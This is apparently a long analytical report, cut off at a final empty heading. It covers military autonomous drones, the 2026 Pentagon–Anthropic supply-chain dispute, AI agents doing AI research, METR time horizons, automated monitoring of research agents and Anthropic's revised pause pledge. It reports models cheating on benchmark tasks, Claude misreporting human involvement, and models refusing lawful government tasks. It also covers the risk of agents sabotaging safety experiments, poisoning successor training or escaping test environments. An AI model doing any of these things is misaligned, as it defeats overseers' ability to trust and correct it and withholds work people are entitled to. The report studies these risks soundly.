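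If one operator supervises 24 drones and each proposes a target once a minute, he has at most 2.5 seconds to judge each proposal from a small and possibly blurred image. Programmers who approve a coding agent's commands face far less pressure and still stop reading the commands carefully. Most current drones do not work this way, but an army that wants one person to control dozens of them will probably move in this direction unless it limits how many targets the drones can propose.

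David Petraeus, a former director of the CIA, and the technology expert Isaac Flanagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that, because of jamming and air defences, "no commander can count on continuous human control". This explains why armies want autonomy, but it does not settle how much they should accept. A commander could still require a drone that loses its link to crash harmlessly, return, or attack only a target that a person had already marked, though each option would result in fewer successful strikes.

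People can lose control of these weapons in two main ways. The software may misidentify something, as the Lancet did when it turned from a vehicle to debris, or it may attack before anyone can judge whether the target is lawful. Either failure can kill people even if the drone works as its designers intended. Under the UN panel's broad definition, this is a partial loss of control, lasting from a few seconds of terminal guidance to however long a searching drone has fuel. Russia and Ukraine can still stop further launches. When a jammed drone over Kyiv looks for something else to hit, it does so because its programmers decided before the flight that it should.

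## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons

Ukraine is adopting autonomous drones without a legal definition of an autonomous weapon. The United States has had written rules on these weapons since 2012, but they are permissive. Anthropic tried to hold the American military to a stricter limit through a contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted legally.

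### What the American rules allow

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon meets this definition even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and track potential targets, suggest which to attack first and steer the weapon to them.

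Under these definitions, a Ukrainian drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous. A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group, though a particular formation of enemy tanks can. The Russian drone that apparently picked out propane tanks at a petrol station would probably be autonomous too, even though people had chosen the petrol station.

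The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires that their design allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who chose the area, the time and the kind of target might have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody saw the specific target before the weapon hit it. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version, and that the directive helped the United States keep developing and acquiring such weapons.

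The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires three senior officials to approve each one before formal development and again before troops can use it. Among other things, they must verify that the weapon will either complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or stop or request an operator's input. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets requires another review. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive excludes cyber operations, so an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network needs no approval under it.

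The definitions were still contentious in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they needed an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

Because the directive permits autonomous weapons, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" of an AI model can cover using the model in such weapons. The Pentagon can also rewrite or waive its own directive, but it needs a supplier's agreement to change a contract.

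### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next and notes which facts the two sides dispute. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

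Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

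In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft contracts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Under the directive, the under secretary is one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters development. Amodei argued that Claude was not safe for either use and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

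Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other by implying that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it, and Lin later counted this against the government.

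The Pentagon said publicly that it wanted neither of the uses that Anthropic prohibited. According to the radio station WFMD, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement". That wording does not rule out all autonomous weapons. A weapon that selects its own targets after a soldier switches it on has had some human involvement, but it still counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's own directive.

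Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

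Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March under a procurement law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. He also used a second procurement law, section 4713 of Title 41, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

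### A tool that may refuse, and a tool that may make mistakes

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander cannot rely on a tool that may refuse a lawful task. Suppose the crew of an air-defence battery uses an AI model to sort radar signals, and the model declines because the request resembles something its developer trained it to avoid. The crew may have only seconds to find another way to sort them. Such a refusal can result from training a model to respect a contract's limit, though not from the written limit alone, since the trained model may also refuse things the contract allows.

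A milder problem had already occurred in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Lin gave this little weight because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. She also noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it, and that a deployed version does not change by itself. Tests should catch common refusals, but they are less likely to catch a rare one in a situation that nobody thought to test, and such situations arise often in war.

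The Pentagon also objected to a private company having a say in military decisions. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer to make to a military, but it was an offer to relax the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, and Amodei had publicly acknowledged that military decisions belong to the Pentagon.

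Anthropic's best argument is that current models are not reliable enough to select targets. Amodei said that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". A mistaken attack can kill people, whereas a coding agent's mistakes can often be reversed. Experience in Ukraine partly supports him, because recognition software there still misses targets that human pilots can spot. But that software is quite different from Claude, so its failures are weak evidence of how well Claude would do.

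This objection could weaken as models improve, but Anthropic's objection to surveillance is partly one of principle. It told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and it describes mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. A more accurate model would not remove that concern and might make it worse.

Both sides were worried about unpredictability. When the appeals court heard the case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the Pentagon cannot predict when a model will refuse an order, it also cannot be sure when the model will choose the wrong target. This unpredictability is a reason for the Pentagon to distrust a supplier with strong views of its own, but it is an equally good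 reason not to let the supplier's model decide when to fire.

The Pentagon could have resolved its concern by buying a different model, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. The legal question was whether the government could do more than stop using Anthropic's model.

### Why the courts disagreed

Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the two bans on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

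The final rulings also went in opposite directions. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. (The Clearinghouse's summary says that Henderson thought Anthropic did meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. This appears to be a slip, since her published words say the opposite.)

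| Question | Judge Lin | Appeals court majority |
|---|---|---|
| What was under challenge? | The section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The section 4713 designation |
| What is a supply chain risk? | Covert sabotage by an adversary | It depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
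| Was there a real danger to military systems? | No sign that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | Yes, because restrictions in Claude had already blocked government tasks |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |

Part of the difference comes from the two laws. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin took this to mean hidden acts, which would exclude a company that argues openly about contract terms. Section 4713 includes the phrase "otherwise manipulate". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a safety restriction that a company announces in advance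 can count as manipulation, just as a secret flaw can.

Henderson thought this applied the law far too broadly. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company openly building safety restrictions into its products.

The courts also disagreed about the facts, especially whether Anthropic could enforce its limits. Lin wrote that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic cannot access a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Both were partly right, because Anthropic cannot alter the version the Pentagon already has but could train the next one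 to refuse more, and the Pentagon would decide whether to install it.

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but a week later he mentioned only the risk from updates. Lin treated this change as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. The change also left the government with a better argument, because Anthropic does control how it trains new models.

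The two courts disagreed most directly about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his post, and Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin found no record of a supply chain concern from the two years in which the Pentagon had used Claude under the same two restrictions. The majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal to sign, not its views on AI policy, had caused the exclusion.

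Lin was also judging more extreme measures, including Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised this ban. The narrower case in Washington was easier for the government to defend, because declining to use a company's software looks less like punishment than stopping others from doing unrelated business with it.

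The Pentagon can currently keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors, but it does not require anyone to buy from Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported for Law360. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but they show that a panel's ruling may not be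 final.

### Does the case teach companies to drop their limits?

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the sanctions, as Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. This fits the competition argument that a company that keeps a limit loses business to a rival almost immediately.

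It is less clear what OpenAI gave up to get the agreement. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". An angry memo from a competitor is poor evidence that a safeguard does not work, but it does suggest that OpenAI had asked for one. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so rival suppliers presumably had to accept it. A supplier could accept that clause and still keep technical safeguards against unlawful uses, but it would be much harder to keep a ban on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon considers lawful.

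Anthropic says the case will lead companies to give in to the Pentagon's demands, and argues in its petition that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing them (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Henderson similarly argued in dissent that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

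The sums involved support this argument. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the Pentagon agreement could have paid per year on average. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the sanctions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The charge for causing harm in the two-firm example gave both firms a reason to keep human review, but here the largest customer tried to penalize a supplier for keeping a safeguard, which gives suppliers a reason to drop safeguards.

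The lesson may not be so simple. Anthropic, which had the most to lose, has kept both limits. It gave up most of its other restrictions in ordinary bargaining, so wanting to keep a customer loosened its policy more than the threats did. The government also still wanted its products. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Companies that do not sell to the Pentagon have little to fear from the September ruling.

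Employees of OpenAI and Google, which also have the Pentagon as a customer, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did technology trade associations and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. The contractors' associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. This fear could change how companies negotiate, but it doesn't show that any particular company has removed a limit because of the case.

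The lesson also depends on which court is right about the government's motive. If Lin is right that the government punished Anthropic mainly for criticising it in public, a company might keep its limits by negotiating quietly. If the D.C. Circuit majority is right that the refusal itself was enough to prompt the government's action, staying quiet would not have helped.

The majority's reasoning could also discourage suppliers from building limits into their models, which neither side seems to want. Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to train its restrictions into Claude, so a supplier might conclude that it is safer to write a limit into a contract than to train it into a model. Limits that are only in a contract are easier to ignore, particularly if the supplier cannot see how its customer uses the model. The Pentagon would get a more obedient tool but lose a check on its operators' mistakes.

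### A new command for autonomous warfare

Anthropic's refusal does not stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons. The attack drones in Ukraine and Russia recognise targets with programs that run on small, cheap computers, and an army can build these programs without Claude. Large language models would be more useful for sorting intelligence or coordinating many machines, and other companies sell them.

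Meanwhile, demand for autonomous weapons is growing. On 30 September, five days after the appeals court's ruling, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots to all the armed services. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a four-star officer would lead it, and the last new American command of this kind was Space Command in 2019. Hegseth said that the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supports it. He wants the United States to buy many cheap weapons alongside the few expensive ones it has traditionally bought.

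Owen West took leave from his post as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to lead Project Agincourt, a team that has a year to set up the command. Hegseth named the project after the battle of 1415, in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army in heavy armour. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the team had set these dates:

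| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and manage its own affairs |
| 7 January 2027 | Send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Have the command working at a basic level |

Congress could slow this down. The National Law Review says that the president can create the command under existing law, but that the Senate would have to confirm its commander and that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Vincent, however, reports that the command itself needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. Congress may not resist much, since the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a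 similar command in its annual defence bill, though with more limited purchasing powers.

Without waiting for the new command, the acting army secretary ordered the army on 1 October to speed up work on autonomous artillery and other long-range fires, combat vehicles, supply boats and reconnaissance systems, aiming to field them by the 2028 financial year. Much of this equipment need not choose its own targets. An autonomous boat that delivers ammunition, for example, is unarmed and falls outside Directive 3000.09. Autonomous fires are more likely to need the senior officials' approval. The deadline will put pressure on that review, and the officials who conduct it work for the department that set the deadline.

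International rules put little extra restraint on the Pentagon. The main talks on autonomous weapons, at the United Nations in Geneva, work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, and they had produced no treaty when the Pentagon reissued its directive in 2023. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, noted that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" had been central to the US position in the UN talks, and that the new directive kept it. A treaty in those words would leave each government to decide how much judgment is appropriate. The Red Cross wants much firmer rules and opposes AI weapons without human involvement. Security experts in both the United States and China have called for agreed limits on military AI, including in nuclear weapons systems, but their governments still disagree on AI policy.

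## AI companies handing research to their own models

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable to choose targets, but it has given Claude a growing share of the research used to build its successors. These positions are compatible because a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. AI companies also have stronger reasons than most of their customers to let agents work alone. They can use new models months before anyone else, and a company that speeds up its research can pull ahead of its rivals in everything it sells. If competition pushes people to give up step-by-step approval, it will probably do so early at AI companies.

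### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

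Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found none at AL5.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. In Anthropic's earlier study of agents' actions, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and a similar error here would understate Claude's autonomy. The rise is too large for small errors to explain, but the 26% figure doesn't measure how closely people supervised the work or how much the work mattered.

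The same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

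OpenAI's research agents still need human help. Over six months, agents completed fewer than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without any human intervention. Their unaided share of all attempts was even smaller, because this figure excludes failures. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

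However, waiting for people slows agents down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an October report from Anthropic that found agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. An agent that never had to wait could finish the same session in a fifth of the time, so Anthropic has a reason to close the deployment overhang by giving its agents more latitude.

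### What a time horizon measures

Whether people can safely leave an agent alone depends on how often it fails. METR measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays programmers to do a set of tasks and times them. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to write special code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes a person about eight hours. METR then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

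GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5 (2025) had one of about three hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of five to 61 hours. METR thought companies' internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Such tasks are expensive to create, and when a model can do nearly all of the existing ones, a few results can change the estimate a lot. Models also sometimes cheat. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

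The horizon is shorter if the model has to be more reliable, falling from 12 hours to about 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. METR found that the two horizons had grown at very similar rates, so the gap is not closing. The table extends the same curve to higher success rates.

| Success rate | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | about 27 minutes |
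| 95% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 45 seconds |

The last three rows are calculated from the first two, assuming METR's S-shaped (logistic) curve still holds at these success rates. An agent might do better than this on short, familiar jobs.

Suppose a task would take a researcher 12 hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes her three. If the attempt fails half the time and she then does the task herself, she spends nine hours on average, so delegating is worthwhile. But if she stops checking, half the results she relies on will be wrong. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, can help her decide what to delegate. To leave the agent unchecked, she would need a far higher success rate, which it may reach only on tasks that take a person minutes.

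### Two papers that failed review

METR's tasks have answers that a program or a person can score, but much research does not. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, web access, $3,000 of model usage and extra money for computing. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading AI conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, the agents' papers received a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

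The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed computing problems, though people had to fix one fault in the software that ran the agents. In a survey before the experiments, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. After a few signals from inside the model failed, it concluded that no such signal would work, which the human reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. They also left more than half of their model-usage budgets unspent and exceeded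 the conference's page limit.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been biased, because they knew that AI had written the work and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, also expect AI to spread slowly. But they and their colleagues published the reviews, and they say the papers were bad enough that bias could hardly explain the scores. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when tested on one of the questions. Newer models may do better, although Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test in which none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for employees on real work tasks.

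Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from trying many variations and keeping whichever scores best, agents could speed it up greatly even if they never write a good paper.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

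METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If that is right, without the extra help Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. The benchmarks also mostly have clear answers, so they may not measure the skills the agents lacked in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

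Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress has not sped up as much, partly because AI helps with only some of the work. If AI makes 80% of a project ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole project becomes only 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only five times as fast. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, The Decoder reported.

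The employees may also be overestimating their productivity gains. When they reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, Mythos, Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that their work had become about 1.55 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated a larger gain. Anthropic had said its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and he inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his estimate, which assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before.

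Better AI can speed up the research that improves it, but the gains may shrink with each round. For example, the first speedup might be 20%, the resulting improvements might add another 10%, and the next ones 5%. If the gains keep halving, research will end up less than 50% faster than at the start. If each gain is instead at least as large as the last, research will keep accelerating without any more people or chips. The outcome depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much experiments depend on scarce computing power. A paper that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed for METR in July models whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself.

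The evidence from Anthropic is inconclusive. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it. METR also found that AI was contributing mainly as an assistant to human researchers, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Until then, faster research still depends on people choosing and combining the improvements.

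### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that if the trend in time horizons continued, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. Reliability would still be a problem. If the 80% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, stayed at an eighth of the 50% horizon, a model that could do two 40-hour weeks of work half the time would manage only ten hours of work at 80%.

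OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system it describes would work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet this target without removing people from research. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's results put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear, but noted that some earlier forecasts had been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

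Shortages of energy or chips could still flatten the trend, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. Recent progress has also come partly from companies using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. That share cannot keep growing indefinitely, so this source of progress may weaken. Narayanan and Kapoor's much slower forecast concerns the wider economy, so it could hold even if AI companies automated most of their own research by 2028.

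*When AI Builds AI*, a CSET workshop report from January 2026, concluded that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Evidence since then makes it likely that agents will lead more research in 2027, but there is much weaker evidence that they will do so without human direction. Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's work within months, but it still did none of that work at AL5.

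### Supervising a system that helps build its successor

An agent's mistake in an ordinary program usually damages only that program, but a mistake in an AI company's research can affect how the next model behaves. That model may then do more of the research and help check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage safety experiments or poison the training of future models. An agent could also do harm by accident, for example by writing a faulty safety test that a dangerous model passes. The Decoder reports that Anthropic worries about misalignment compounding from one model to the next until people lose control.

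Anthropic already depends heavily on software to watch its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached people. Some automatic sorting is unavoidable at that volume, but it means a person can catch a problem only if the software ranks it among the worst 50. Monitors built from the same company's models may also share the agents' blind spots.

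Faster progress also leaves reviewers less time. If models improve twice as fast, a safety team that used to have a year to study a given amount of progress has six months. A company's own reports may also give outsiders too little warning. In May METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case on automated research, partly because it overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR said Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

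In a reply printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the acceleration could help other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood against its safety policy. His reason for secrecy is plausible, but withholding this information also prevents outsiders from judging whether human oversight is keeping up.

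Automated research could also improve oversight, because agents can work on safety too. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, but about 12% of the computing power used for research by AI itself. These figures may be too low, because Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. It is unclear whether safety research benefits from agents as much as capability research does. Confirming that a model will behave well when nobody is checking is harder than confirming that it has become better at programming, which a test score can show. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's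 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of growing dangers from the acceleration and hopes the industry will slow down.

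## Promises to pause under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down without waiting for the rest of the industry, and both have promised to do so in some circumstances. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. These promises are a good test of the competition argument, because a company that keeps its promise risks falling behind rivals that carry on.

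### Anthropic's pledge and its revision

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy defined levels of AI capability and the safety and security measures each would require, and that Anthropic would stop if its models advanced before the measures were ready. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

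In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, the news site Semafor reported. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

The main argument for the change is that a company achieves little by pausing alone. According to Fudan University's summary of one report, a laboratory that stopped while its rivals advanced would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. The report therefore recommends a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped.

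This reasoning is stronger for some dangers than for others. One company's pause won't do much to stop criminals from using advanced models to design weapons once a rival sells a similar model. But a company whose own agents might break out of its test environment can prevent that by pausing, whatever its rivals do.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers did not make similar commitments, but critics recall employees describing the pledge as binding. If a company can withdraw a pledge when it becomes burdensome, rivals have little reason to rely on it.

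The new condition also makes a pause least likely when the race is close. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so such a rule would not require either to pause, however dangerous its models were. A binding pledge would be most useful in this situation, because in the race model described earlier, a leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to take risks.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

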